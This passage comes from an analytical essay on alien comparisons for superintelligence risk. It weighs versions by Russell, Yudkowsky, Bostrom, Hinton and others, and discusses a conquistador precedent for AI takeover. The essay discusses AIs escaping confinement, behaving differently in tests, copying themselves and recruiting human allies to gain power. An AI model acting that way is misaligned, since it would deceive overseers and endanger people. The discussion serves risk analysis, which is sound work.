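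These numbers are people's degrees of belief, based on arguments like the one above and on experience with weaker systems. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Asking more experts would show what experts believe, but they have mostly read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

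Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objects to such numbers for roughly this reason. In an October 2026 interview that Geo News covered in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026), he said of Hinton's estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He is right that Hinton didn't measure anything. But a month earlier Huang had said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He didn't measure that either, and it is a much stronger claim than 10%, because it requires certainty that at least one premise is false. Geo News reports his claim as virtually no chance of extinction by 2030, which is easier to defend because the period is so short.

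Huang also suspects that AI leaders have ulterior motives for frightening people, and Hinton suggests that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. Both suspicions are reasonable, but neither helps much in deciding who is right. Nvidia would profit from selling chips whether or not superintelligence was dangerous, and a company that warned about its own product might be sincere or advertising the product's power.

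Hinton's better argument is that we would have no second chance if AI took control, so even a small probability of that deserves attention. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A government doesn't need to know whether the probability is 5% or 20% to justify spending heavily on prevention, but it would need to know before accepting the drawbacks of a worldwide ban.

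## The alien comparison: its versions and what each is meant to convey

An argument with five premises is hard to set out in a television interview, so speakers with a minute to explain the danger of superintelligence often compare it to an alien intelligence. Some describe a civilisation on its way to Earth, others describe one that has already landed, and in the most recent versions companies are making the aliens. Each version conveys something different about superintelligence, and listeners may infer more from it than the speaker can support.

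### How an analogy works

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the best-known account of analogy in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She argued that people match objects in the source with objects in the target, then carry over the relations between those objects and drop most of the objects' own properties. One of her examples compares the atom with the solar system, matching the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. A student carries over the idea that a heavy body attracts lighter ones, which go around it, but doesn't conclude that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

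People don't carry over every relation either. The sun is hotter than the planets, yet nobody infers that the nucleus is hotter than the electrons. Gentner attributes this to a preference for relations that belong to a connected system, especially a system of causes. The sun's attraction helps explain why the planets orbit, but its temperature doesn't.

An analogy can also suggest something new about the target. If listeners know a fact about the source that fits the system of relations, they tend to assume that a matching fact holds for the target. In the usual alien comparison, the aliens match the AI, and humans match themselves. The aliens are more capable than we are and we don't know what they want, so we have reason to fear them. Listeners who accept the match apply both the fear and its causes to AI, but not unrelated details such as the aliens' spaceships.

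Gentner's theory covers which inferences people draw from an analogy, and those inferences can be false. Comparing an atom to the solar system suggests that electrons could orbit for billions of years, as planets do. But according to early 20th-century physics, an orbiting electron would radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus almost at once. Physicists had to study atoms to find out why that doesn't happen.

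### Russell's message from an approaching civilisation

Stuart Russell describes his version of the comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a 2013 talk at an art gallery in south London, he asked what would be the biggest event in the future of humanity. His candidates included a visit from a superior alien civilisation and the invention of superintelligent AI, and he chose the AI. He then asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had announced they would arrive in 30 to 50 years. He thought "pandemonium" was too weak a word for what would follow, whereas people had barely reacted to the prospect of superintelligence.

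For a later talk, he turned the idea into an exchange of emails. The aliens write to humanity, care of the United Nations, to warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. They get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

The emails convey a deadline and public complacency. They include almost nothing about the aliens, who are "superior" in some unstated way and don't mention whether they are coming to trade or to conquer. This vagueness is a strength, because an unknown visitor with much better technology would be reason enough to prepare, so Russell doesn't need his audience to believe that the aliens are hostile.

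Russell made the same point in 2014 with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, in an article for *The Independent* prompted by the science-fiction film *Transcendence*. They wrote that if a superior civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, we would hardly ask it to call when it got here and promise to leave the lights on, but that this was "more or less what is happening with AI". They thought very little serious research on the risks was going on outside a few non-profit institutes.

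Other writers have repeated the passage for years, often crediting only Hawking. Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*, an extract from a book by the journalist Bryan Walsh, does so. Walsh uses the passage against people who treat "not soon" as if it meant "never", such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The alien comparison suits Walsh's argument because nobody would think a fleet harmless just because it was 40 years away.

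Both parts of the message have dated, however. Russell's talk was 13 years ago, so the near end of his range is now only 17 years away. It is also harder to accuse people of complacency, as the out-of-office joke did. On 13 September 2026 the presenter George Stephanopoulos opened his programme by saying that extreme worry about AI's existential risk had gone mainstream that week, according to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 9-13-26* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed in public that development must slow down.

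### Yudkowsky's fast thinkers

Eliezer Yudkowsky reversed the roles in *That Alien Message*, a short story he posted online in 2008. In a world where humans have an average IQ of 140, the stars begin one night to change in brightness, one per second, in a pattern that turns out to be a message. Over a very long time, people work out that beings in a larger universe are simulating ours. These beings are rather stupid, and so slow that three of their days last half a billion years for us. The humans learn the physics and psychology of the outer world from very little data, and outwit the beings before they suspect anything.

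In this story, we are the AI and the aliens are its makers. Yudkowsky was arguing against the idea that an AI would be safe if its makers kept it in a sealed computer and gave it very little information. Readers who would normally sympathize with the makers side with the humans instead and become impatient with the aliens' slowness. The story conveys speed and superior ability better than any other version, because readers can imagine what people would do with half a billion years.

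The characters in this version of the comparison want to survive and to be free of their makers because they are human, so the story doesn't convey unfamiliar motives at all. No reader asks why they would try to escape, but for an actual AI that question is one of the main points in dispute.

In a 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, Yudkowsky again compared the AI to aliens. He told readers to picture a hostile superhuman AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", which starts out confined to computers in a world of creatures it finds stupid and slow. At a million times human speed, the civilisation would have nearly two years to think during each of our minutes and about 2,700 years during each day. The speed ratio in the short story is much larger and works out at about 60 billion.

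The word "civilization" suggests specialists who check one another's work, as well as speed. Such a group is less likely to make a mistake or get stuck than the single clever character most readers imagine. The image is also closer to the more demanding definitions of superintelligence, which compare an AI with large groups of experts. But Yudkowsky describes the AI as hostile from the start, so the image can only help readers see how badly a conflict would go, and he has to argue separately that there would be one.

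### Bostrom's green scaly alien

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that an AI could be far less human-like in its motives than a "green scaly space alien". The alien would presumably be a product of evolution, so we could guess at some of what it wants. It would probably care about food, injury and offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also resent cheats and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of this for its own sake.

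This version conveys only unfamiliar motives. It also implies that the other versions could mislead. If Bostrom is right, an audience that pictures aliens will expect the AI to have something like pride, fear or a wish for territory, and might hope to bargain with it on that basis. But he claims only that such unfamiliar motives are possible. An AI that learned from billions of pages of human writing might be much more familiar than an alien.

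### Hinton's aliens: good English, an invasion fleet and new beings

Geoffrey Hinton has used the alien comparison more persistently than anyone else, and has changed it over time. In The Spectator's interview *‘We may be history’* (2023), he said it was as if aliens had landed and "we haven't quite realised it yet because they speak very good English". Like Russell's version, this one is about complacency. But in Russell's version people ignore aliens who are still decades away, whereas in Hinton's the aliens have already arrived and people mistake them for something ordinary, because a chatbot that writes like a helpful colleague doesn't seem foreign.

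In a later version, given in an interview with the podcast Keen On, he argued that we should be as concerned as if we had seen an alien invasion fleet through a telescope, according to the programme's notes. The aliens in Russell's version announce themselves by email, which a doubter could suspect is a hoax, whereas astronomers could see and track a fleet. Like the emails, the fleet conveys a deadline, but it is much more frightening because invaders have already decided what to do with us. That also makes the comparison less fair, because nobody has observed the intentions of a superintelligence, and the word "invasion" presupposes that they are hostile.

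Since 2025 Hinton has mostly spoken of "alien beings" that companies are creating. The phrase appears in the titles of an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), and of an MIT lecture, *Living with Alien Beings*. In the lecture's abstract, Hinton promised to discuss the risk that AI will take over and why the public isn't more scared of it, and to argue against the idea that AIs can't have subjective experience. Fakti.bg reported that he told the *Guardian* that society has only a few years to adapt to humans not being the only intelligent species. According to a Bulgarian report, 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, he told Channel 4 News that companies were making these beings ever more intelligent and determined, and that we wouldn't want to share the planet with them.

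Calling AIs "alien beings" implies that they are beings, as well as that they have superior ability. At a conference in New York in May 2026, Hinton compared the coming change with the shocks that Copernicus and Darwin gave to human pride. He said that Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin made us animals, and now we will no longer be "the only beings around". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, covers both Hinton's remarks and a reply by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said that researchers are making "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings", which he considers a very different thing.

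The argument for catastrophe depends on what a system can do and what it tries to do, so an AI that drained a country's bank accounts would be just as dangerous if it had no experiences. Lichtenberg therefore goes too far in concluding that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about beings. Marcus's objection does show why "beings" is a risky word for a speaker who only wants to convey danger. It starts a second argument, about consciousness, which such a speaker doesn't need to win, though Hinton evidently wants to make both arguments.

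### Coxon and the summoned species

The version that spread most widely in 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. His 8 September post on X had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). On Stephanopoulos's programme on 13 September, he said that superintelligence had "been likened to summoning an alien species" (quoted in NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species*), and that thinking of it as an alien mind we don't fully understand was terrifying even without a concrete scenario.

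Coxon doesn't say when his aliens will arrive or what they can do. His point is mostly that we don't understand the mind we are dealing with, and so can't predict what it will want. The word "summoning" adds that people are bringing the danger on themselves, and it suggests a magician who can call something up but can't send it back. Elon Musk used the same verb in 2014, when he said that AI developers were summoning a demon.

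He also used the comparison in place of a scenario. This is partly justified, because a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. But the beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win. A sceptic who asks for a scenario often wants to know why an AI would act against us at all, and "we don't fully understand it" is a weak answer, because people have no reason to fear many of the things they don't understand.

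Coxon was careful to attribute the comparison to other people, but in the Russian translation, in the news agency RIA Novosti's *Экс-сотрудник Anthropic сравнил ИИ с разумом пришельца* (2026), he calls it quite apt. NDTV's headline turns the comparison into a literal claim that we are summoning an alien species. The English wording is the better source for quoting the remark.

### Carlsmith's "second species" argument

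Carlsmith needed a long report to reach his estimate of about 5%, but he also has an argument for when he has only two sentences. Carlsmith sets it out in *Gentleness and the Artificial Other*, a 2024 essay, and considers it the most succinct argument for AI risk. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." (He writes "AGIs", but AI more powerful than humanity is closer to what most people call superintelligence.)

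He immediately adds that this is "very far from airtight logic", and the gaps are easy to find. The premise includes the claim that AI would be more powerful than us, which is one of the main things a sceptic doubts. It also leaves out what the second species wants. And the conclusion is about how we should feel, so someone could accept it and still think a catastrophe was unlikely.

When there is time, Carlsmith sometimes adds that if superintelligent AIs end up with goals that conflict with human interests, we won't be able to stop them. This addition improves the argument because it specifies when the AIs' power would be dangerous. It leaves open whether their goals will conflict with ours, and Carlsmith refers readers to his more rigorous work on that question.

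Russell has made a similar argument. According to Good Morning America, he told ABC News that systems more intelligent than humans would have more power over the world than we do, just as we have more power than other species. Carlsmith assumes that AI would be more powerful, while Russell infers it from AI's greater intelligence, by analogy with our own position on Earth.

In his essay, Carlsmith presents the alien comparison as a variant of another argument. People ask what you would do if you learned that aliens were on their way, and expect you to agree that it would be scary. He says this too is far from a knock-down case, since "we get to build the aliens in question", but he thinks it draws on something real.

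Both versions rely on a story of conflict between species, in which the newcomer is a threat or a competitor. Carlsmith's main regret is that this leaves out wonder, which he thinks should also be part of meeting a new kind of mind. He remembers using GPT-3, an early language model, and wanting to ask it gently what it was. He recommends the film *Arrival*, in which scientists hold up a whiteboard with the word "human" on it and one of the aliens answers by spraying ink in an intricate pattern. An audience thinking of *Arrival* will understand the comparison quite differently from one thinking of an invasion. Speakers can't fully control this, because people know aliens only from stories and everyone has seen different ones.

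### Getting attention, explaining an idea and giving evidence

People use alien comparisons to get attention, to explain an idea, and as evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. A comparison can be very good for one of these purposes and useless for another.

Coxon's remark probably helped to get attention. NDTV and RIA Novosti both put it in their headlines, though ABC News' own written report of the interview, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), leaves it out. But the widely quoted lines from the post that made him famous were about companies gambling with people's lives and did not mention aliens, so a plain statement from the right person can evidently attract at least as much attention.

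An explanation has to give listeners a new idea or make an existing one clearer. Yudkowsky's short story helps them understand a superintelligence's speed. Bostrom's scaly alien helps them understand its motives by showing how much we take for granted even when we try to imagine something strange. Neither comparison has to be true to be useful, just as a teacher can use the solar system to introduce the atom and correct the picture later.

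Evidence is different, because it has to make the conclusion more likely to be true. The message in the 2014 article is a good test, as it is among the best of the alien comparisons for the other two purposes. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. If a superior alien civilisation told us that it would arrive in a few decades, we ought to start preparing now.
2. Superintelligence is like that civilisation in every way that affects whether we ought to prepare.
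3. So we ought to start preparing for superintelligence now.

This comparison gets attention because it is funny and slightly embarrassing. It also shows that a danger can be decades away and still need work today. The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone would reject the first premise.

Only the second premise is hard to accept. It requires believing that superintelligence is coming within decades, that it could be more powerful than humanity, that it might not wish us well, and that early work would help. Anyone who already believes all this can reach the conclusion without the aliens. The story also gives skeptics no reason to accept the premise if they think superintelligence is impossible or 300 years away.

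Probability theory gives the same result. Let H be the claim that superintelligence is a serious danger in the coming decades, and let E be a new piece of information. Bayes' rule shows how far E should change someone's confidence in H:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

- The last fraction is the odds that the person gave H before learning E.
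- The fraction on the left is the odds they should give H afterwards.
- The fraction in the middle compares how likely E would be if H were true with how likely it would be if H were false.

The fact that someone can tell a story in which an alien civilisation announces its arrival is not evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. A good writer could tell the story equally well either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. A listener who put the danger at 5% before hearing the story should still put it at 5% afterwards.

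Who makes the comparison can matter. Hinton and Coxon have both worked on these systems, and they would probably be less inclined to talk about aliens if nothing they knew had worried them, so their alarm is some evidence. But it is ordinary expert testimony, and it would be just as strong without the comparison.

A listener can also be right to change her behaviour after hearing the story, even though it contains no new information. She may have believed for years that a dangerous superintelligence was likely by 2050 without thinking about what followed. If the out-of-office reply makes her notice that her plans don't fit her beliefs, she has corrected a mistake. Russell and his co-authors were mainly addressing people like her, so it would be unfair to criticize their passage as a failed proof.

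The other versions have similar gaps when people treat them as evidence:

| Version | What it mainly conveys | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 story | Speed and superior ability | An AI would want to escape |
| Yudkowsky, TIME article | Speed and superior ability | The AI is hostile |
| Bostrom, scaly alien | Unfamiliar motives | What is possible in theory is likely in practice |
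| Hinton, good English | Public complacency | There is something alien behind the fluent language |
| Hinton, invasion fleet | A deadline | The newcomers mean us harm |
| Hinton, alien beings | Superior ability | AI systems are beings |
| Coxon, summoned species | Unfamiliar motives | A mind we don't understand is a dangerous one |

Some analogies provide evidence. Researchers test drugs on mice because they have seen how mice respond, and have independent reasons to think that a mouse's liver works much like ours. The alien comparison lacks both. Nobody has seen what a superior civilisation does when it arrives, so its behaviour is as much a guess as the AI's. Russell's form of the second-species argument has slightly more support, since humans did gain power over other animals, largely through intelligence. But that is a single case, and it involves only evolved animals.

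## Checking the comparison: how AI arrives

An alien fleet coming to Earth is very different from a company training a new model, even if both end with people facing something more capable than themselves. Some of the differences make AI safer than equally capable aliens would be, one makes it more dangerous, and the rest could go either way.

| Feature | Alien arrival in most stories | AI development | Effect on the risk |
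|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Comes from outside, fully formed | Companies build and train it here | Lowers it, if the training works |
| Choice | Nobody on Earth can prevent it | Companies and governments can decide not to build it | Lowers it |
| Testing | Everyone meets the visitors at once | Developers can test each system before release | Lowers it, unless systems behave differently in tests |
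| Pace | Sudden | A series of stronger systems, possibly with jumps | Open |
| Unity | One fleet with one plan | Many systems from rival makers | Open |
| Dependence | Brings its own supplies | Needs chips and power that people own | Lowers it for now |
| Knowledge of us | Little | Learned from a large part of what people have written | Open |
| Copying | New members have to grow up and learn | Anyone with the files and enough chips can copy a trained system | Raises it |

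Counting the rows doesn't show which arrival would be safer, because one difference can outweigh all the others. For example, if developers could reliably give an AI the goals they wanted, the speed at which it could copy itself would hardly matter.

### Shaping AI, choosing it and testing it

The most obvious objection to the alien comparison is that people make AI. Grace Kind calls the comparison flawed in *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025), because people will have chances to shape AI that they wouldn't have with an alien civilisation. Matthew Barnett, who in 2024 criticized most of the comparisons used in debates about AI risk, goes further and describes AI arriving more like a new generation of employees than like an alien fleet. He expects companies to build AIs for jobs that people do now, train them on human writing, inspect them, and keep the ones that behave well.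 Customers would want AIs they could trust, and hundreds of millions of people would deal with them as helpers or even friends.

They are right that the opportunity exists, but developers who try to shape an AI's goals may fail. KataGo's developers knew which weakness they wanted to remove from their Go program, and their repair still failed against new attackers. Developers who want an AI to have good goals may not know which fault to look for. Still, nobody could shape the goals of an approaching alien fleet, so even partial success with AI would make this difference lower the risk. How much lower depends on how well alignment works, which the two sides already disagreed about before the comparison with aliens.

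People could decide not to build superintelligence, but they couldn't keep an alien fleet away just by deciding against it. Russell's emails from an approaching civilisation therefore suggest the wrong response. The comparison leads listeners to think about preparing for an arrival, when they might do better to ask whether to build superintelligence at all. Coxon's "summoning" and Hinton's alien beings made by companies avoid this problem, since someone has to do the summoning or the making.

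Very few people can choose whether superintelligence is built, though. A farmer in Peru has about as little influence over what a Californian company trains next as he would have over an alien fleet, and a country that decides against building superintelligence may still have to deal with one built elsewhere.

Developers can put an AI in a difficult situation, restore it to its earlier state, and repeat the test a thousand times with small changes, which nobody could do with an ambassador from another planet. But Carlsmith gives a reason to interpret such tests carefully, which is that companies train AIs to seem human, and the AIs may have incentives to appear more human than they are. He writes that they "will be wearing human costumes". Alien visitors who looked like octopuses would at least remind us that they were strange. Tests are most reassuring about faults that an AI has no reason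 to hide, such as misreading a chart.

### Pace, rivals and dependence

Aliens who could cross interstellar space would almost certainly have better technology than ours when they arrived. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, point out that people have had radio for only about a century and can't yet travel to other stars, so anyone who reached us would probably have had much longer to develop technology. AI, by contrast, started far behind people and has overtaken them at one task after another, which has given us decades to study weaker systems.

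Genewein and colleagues think this could continue, and that society may go through a series of transformative changes instead of a single one when AI reaches human level. A series would give people several chances to correct their mistakes, but there might never be a landing day on which everyone agrees that a decision is needed. A hospital could hand its staff rota to an AI one year, its purchasing the next and most of its diagnoses the year after, and then find that it could no longer manage without the AI. The last few steps could also come very close together if AI speeds up its own development. A gradual start is therefore reassuring about the early systems, but it doesn't settle how risky later ones will be.

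Most alien stories have one fleet with one plan, although Baum and colleagues note that real aliens might be as divided as humans. AI already comes from several competing companies. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways superintelligent systems might organize themselves. Huge numbers of nearly identical copies might share what they learn and cooperate closely, or many kinds of specialists and generalists might compete in something like a market. The copies would be more like the fleet in the stories, and a fault in one would probably be in all of them.

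Many different AI systems could keep one another in check, but building more systems also gives people more chances to build an unsafe one. If 20 companies each have an independent 95% chance of giving their system safe goals, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Whether one failure would be a disaster depends on how well the other 19 systems could contain the unsafe one, which nobody knows yet.

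AI's dependence on people is probably the most reassuring difference at present. An alien fleet would have to bring its own power supply, but AI runs on chips that people make and own, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs. This protection will probably weaken. If computing costs keep falling as fast as they have, a system that now needs an enormous data centre, which inspectors could easily find, might in ten years run on equipment that a small firm could afford. People would still own the equipment, but they would have to monitor much more of it.

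AI also knows far more about us than alien visitors would. Aliens could learn something about us from the broadcasts that leak into space, and Baum and colleagues calculated in 2011 that anyone within 50 light years could be watching our television programmes. But an AI learns from our textbooks, diaries, court records and love letters, and Carlsmith expects a sufficiently superintelligent one to understand people better than they understand themselves. An AI needs that understanding to help people well, but it could also use it to deceive them. Which it does depends on its goals, so this difference from aliens doesn't settle how risky AI is.

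### Copying, speed and shared learning

A bad employee is only one person, but a bad AI could be a million copies. This is the main problem with thinking of AI as a new generation of workers, and it's also a way in which AI could be harder to handle than visitors. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital intelligence has over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve:

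- It can take in and produce information very quickly. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- It can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once, if it has more computing power.
- It can hold much more in its working memory, and it can memorize large parts of the internet.
- It can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while it is running.
- Anyone who runs it can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can stop, restart or restore the copies.
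- Its copies can share what they learn. Identical copies can even exchange the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings, so that each benefits from the experience of all.

Copying and shared learning are the hardest of these to imagine in a living visitor. An alien surgeon would presumably have to train each apprentice, and her skill would die with her. If one copy of an AI learned an operation, a hospital could have 10,000 copies that knew it by that evening. A way to get past a bank's security could spread just as quickly. Deleting one copy achieves very little if somebody has a backup.

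An alien fleet arrives with a certain number of crew, who can increase only as fast as they breed. The number of copies of an AI that people can run depends instead on computing power. If the effective computing power available to AI kept growing tenfold a year for ten years, people could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today. Genewein and colleagues point out that this is more than one for each person alive. Even if spending on computing stopped growing, falling costs alone would let the same budget run about a million copies for each one today.

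These advantages have limits. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else make decisions is not always enough to learn how to make them, so sharing records of experience works less well for some skills than for others. They also think that biological brains, which don't compute digitally, might in principle be more energy-efficient. Copying also helps AI researchers, because it lets them repeat the same test a thousand times. It raises the risk mainly once a system is in use or someone has stolen it.

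### Choosing a comparison to suit the conclusion

Barnett complains more broadly that people choose comparisons to suit the conclusion they want. One of his examples, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra relayed in a podcast interview, compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal shouldn't be a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows how a well-treated creature *could* become dangerous, but it doesn't show that an AI probably will. He thinks listeners come away with a detailed picture of AI that nobody has given them reason to believe.

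The comparison with a retriever also has problems. Breeders could select friendly dogs over many generations, and they were always stronger and cleverer than the dogs. The makers of a superintelligence would at some point lose that advantage. Some of Barnett's readers pointed out that his own picture of the future also has its associations, because AIs that grow up in our society and fill human roles sound a lot like children. He replied that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument.

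Another reply is that calling AI "alien" is unusually honest, because it admits that we don't know what is coming. People can imagine friendly aliens as easily as hostile ones, so on this view the word shouldn't make anybody overconfident. Barnett disagrees, and says the word makes him think of a Hollywood species bent on something like extermination. He is probably closer to the truth about how most audiences react, and a speaker who only wanted to convey ignorance could say "we don't know" instead.

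Barnett also explains that an analogy could count as evidence if one collected all the relevant cases, including those that don't fit the desired conclusion, and worked out how often things went badly. That would be possible for chimpanzees and retrievers but not for alien arrivals, because there are no cases to collect.

### What people know about alien arrivals

Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, let alone one arriving on Earth. Michael Michaud, in a passage that the historian of astronomy Steven Dick quotes at the start of his chapter *History* (2018), says that without confirmed information we can study the consequences of contact only by analogy with ourselves and from what we know of human history and behaviour. Baum and colleagues found that many discussions of contact assume a single scenario based on the author's hopes and fears. They tried to correct this by setting out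 a wide range of helpful, neutral and harmful outcomes. More of their scenarios were harmful than helpful, but they warn that this doesn't make harm more likely, because they listed possibilities without estimating probabilities.

Much of the rest comes from fiction. H. G. Wells published *The War of the Worlds* in 1898, and writers have told stories about Martian invasions ever since. Even Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligent copies that cooperate closely to the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek*.

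History offers some evidence against Russell's prediction that the announcement of an alien visit would cause something worse than pandemonium. Dick describes several occasions when many people thought someone had discovered aliens. In 1835 the *New York Sun* reported that an astronomer had seen winged creatures talking on the Moon, and readers bought more newspapers. Around 1900 the astronomer Percival Lowell persuaded much of the public that Martians had built canals, which caused curiosity and some amusement but no panic.

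The 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds* frightened some listeners who took it for news. Later researchers put their number at perhaps tens of thousands, rather than the millions of legend. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, whom Dick cites, argued that panic is most likely when a threat is ambiguous and seems immediate. The broadcast had Martians landing in New Jersey that same evening, but a fleet due in 40 years might well get the calm reception that Russell found strange in the case of AI. None of these people had received a threat from a superior civilisation, so the evidence is weak, but it's better than intuition alone.

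Human conquest is the other main source of our expectations. According to The Space Review, Stephen Hawking cited Columbus's arrival in the Americas when he warned against drawing aliens' attention to Earth. In *The History of Contact on Earth* (2010), the anthropologist Kathryn Denning asked whether such episodes could provide useful data about contact or only rhetorical emphasis. Kind's list of what invaders might do to us, which includes destroying our habitat and using us for labour, comes largely from how humans have treated other species. She thinks most of these outcomes are unlikely, and that deliberate cruelty in particular is a suspiciously human thing to expect from aliens.

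Someone who compares AI to invading aliens is therefore often comparing it indirectly to European conquerors in the 16th century. The aliens add no information and make it harder to check whether the history supports the conclusion, so it would be better to compare AI with the conquests directly.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso as precedents

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a 2020 talk, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against the view that an AI that started in one laboratory with very little money would need godlike technology to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. His counterexamples were Hernán Cortés, who invaded the Aztec empire in 1519, Francisco Pizarro, who set out to conquer the Incas about ten years later, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and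 1513.

All three had better equipment than most of their opponents, but it was far from godlike. Kokotajlo says their guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords, and many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He thinks they won by gaining allies. A small force wins a battle, some of the losers or the losers' enemies join it, and it can then take on a larger opponent. He expects an AI takeover would mostly not be military, but could grow in a similar way.

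**Local allies.** Historians strongly object to the popular story that a few hundred brave Spaniards defeated an empire. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, argues that the Aztec empire could not have fallen without native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades and supplied tens of thousands of warriors. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, adds that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

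This objection refutes the popular version but mostly supports Kokotajlo's, which puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. If the precedent applies to AI, the danger would come from human groups that allied with an AI because they thought it could help them against their rivals. The Tlaxcaltecs were not foolish to ally with the Spaniards. They fought them first, and afterwards they kept some self-government for the rest of the century. But Carballo explains that the Tlaxcaltecs were used to empires that collected taxes and left local politics alone, whereas Spain was beginning to rule its subjects directly.

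The story of Cortés and the Tlaxcaltecs also makes AI's dependence on humans less reassuring. Cortés relied on the Tlaxcaltecs for food and a safe place to retreat to, so they could probably have defeated him, but they had their own reasons not to.

**Disease.** Barnett and others objected that smallpox and other diseases contributed much more to the conquest of the Americas than technology and cunning did. People who make this argument often cite a death toll of 90% or more. Defenders of the precedent reply that even a tenth of the Aztecs would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Critics answer that a society that has lost nine people in ten can hardly organize a defence.

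Both sides are using the wrong number for Mexico. The medical review *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* estimates that smallpox killed five to eight million of about 25 million people within six months in 1520, which is between a fifth and a third. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) shows that the two other great epidemics began in 1545 and 1576, decades after the Aztec capital fell in 1521, and were probably local fevers that drought made worse. Smallpox still helped Cortés a great deal, because it killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac and the Spaniards were immune. But it also killed many of Cortés's allies, and most of the population survived it.

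The objection is stronger for Peru, where smallpox arrived before the Spaniards did and led to a civil war over the succession. It doesn't apply to Afonso, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese. The conquests are still relevant to AI even where the objection holds. An AI can't catch human diseases, so if one ever helped to cause a pandemic, it would have the same advantage the Spaniards had.

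**Selection of cases.** Kokotajlo chose three conquerors who succeeded. Asked about those who failed, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. The failed conquerors in a Macmillan history textbook include Juan Ponce de León, whom the Calusa killed in Florida in 1521; Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, whose settlement in Georgia fell to sickness and hostile neighbours; and Pánfilo de Narváez, whose expedition ended in a shipwreck near Texas in 1528. In 1520, the governor of Cuba had sent Narváez to replace Cortés, and someone in Narváez's party had brought smallpox to Mexico.

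Kokotajlo responded to the charge that he had cherry-picked his cases. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be others like them, and found Afonso after 20 minutes of searching. But a search for another success can't show how common failure was. He also said that the Aztec and Inca empires were the only major ones in the Americas, so the Spaniards won both of the contests that most resemble a takeover. Two cases are still very few, and both Cortés and Pizarro came close to disaster.

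The failures matter because people write books about the expeditions that succeed, even if most fail. Suppose a force starts with a thousandth of its enemy's strength and doubles in size with each victory. It needs ten victories in a row to catch up. If it has an 80% chance of winning each battle, it will win all ten about 11% of the time.

*Myths of military revolution* (Sharman, 2018) attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and especially to Europeans' deference to powerful non-Western states. That makes Afonso's conquests look less typical of his time. But Europeans became much less deferential once industry had made them stronger, so this history isn't entirely reassuring.

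The harm done by selecting cases depends on what the precedents are used for. Kokotajlo mainly wanted to refute the claim that a takeover requires more power than the rest of the world combined, and one real counterexample is enough for that. Someone estimating the likelihood of an AI takeover would also need to include the failures, and to decide whether a shipwreck in Texas counts as one.

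## Checking the comparison: how unlike ours an AI's mind is

Cortés and the Tlaxcaltecs came from different continents, but they could bargain because each side could guess what the other wanted. Calling a superintelligence an alien mind implies that such guesses would fail. The phrase combines three claims that researchers can test separately: that an AI represents the world differently from us, reasons differently, and wants different things.

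An AI could be unlike us in one of these ways but not the others. It might sort the world into the same objects we do, and think about them much as we do, but still want to cover the planet in solar panels. The argument for catastrophe includes only the claim about wants. Representation and reasoning matter because they affect how easily people could notice that an AI had bad goals.

### The space of possible minds

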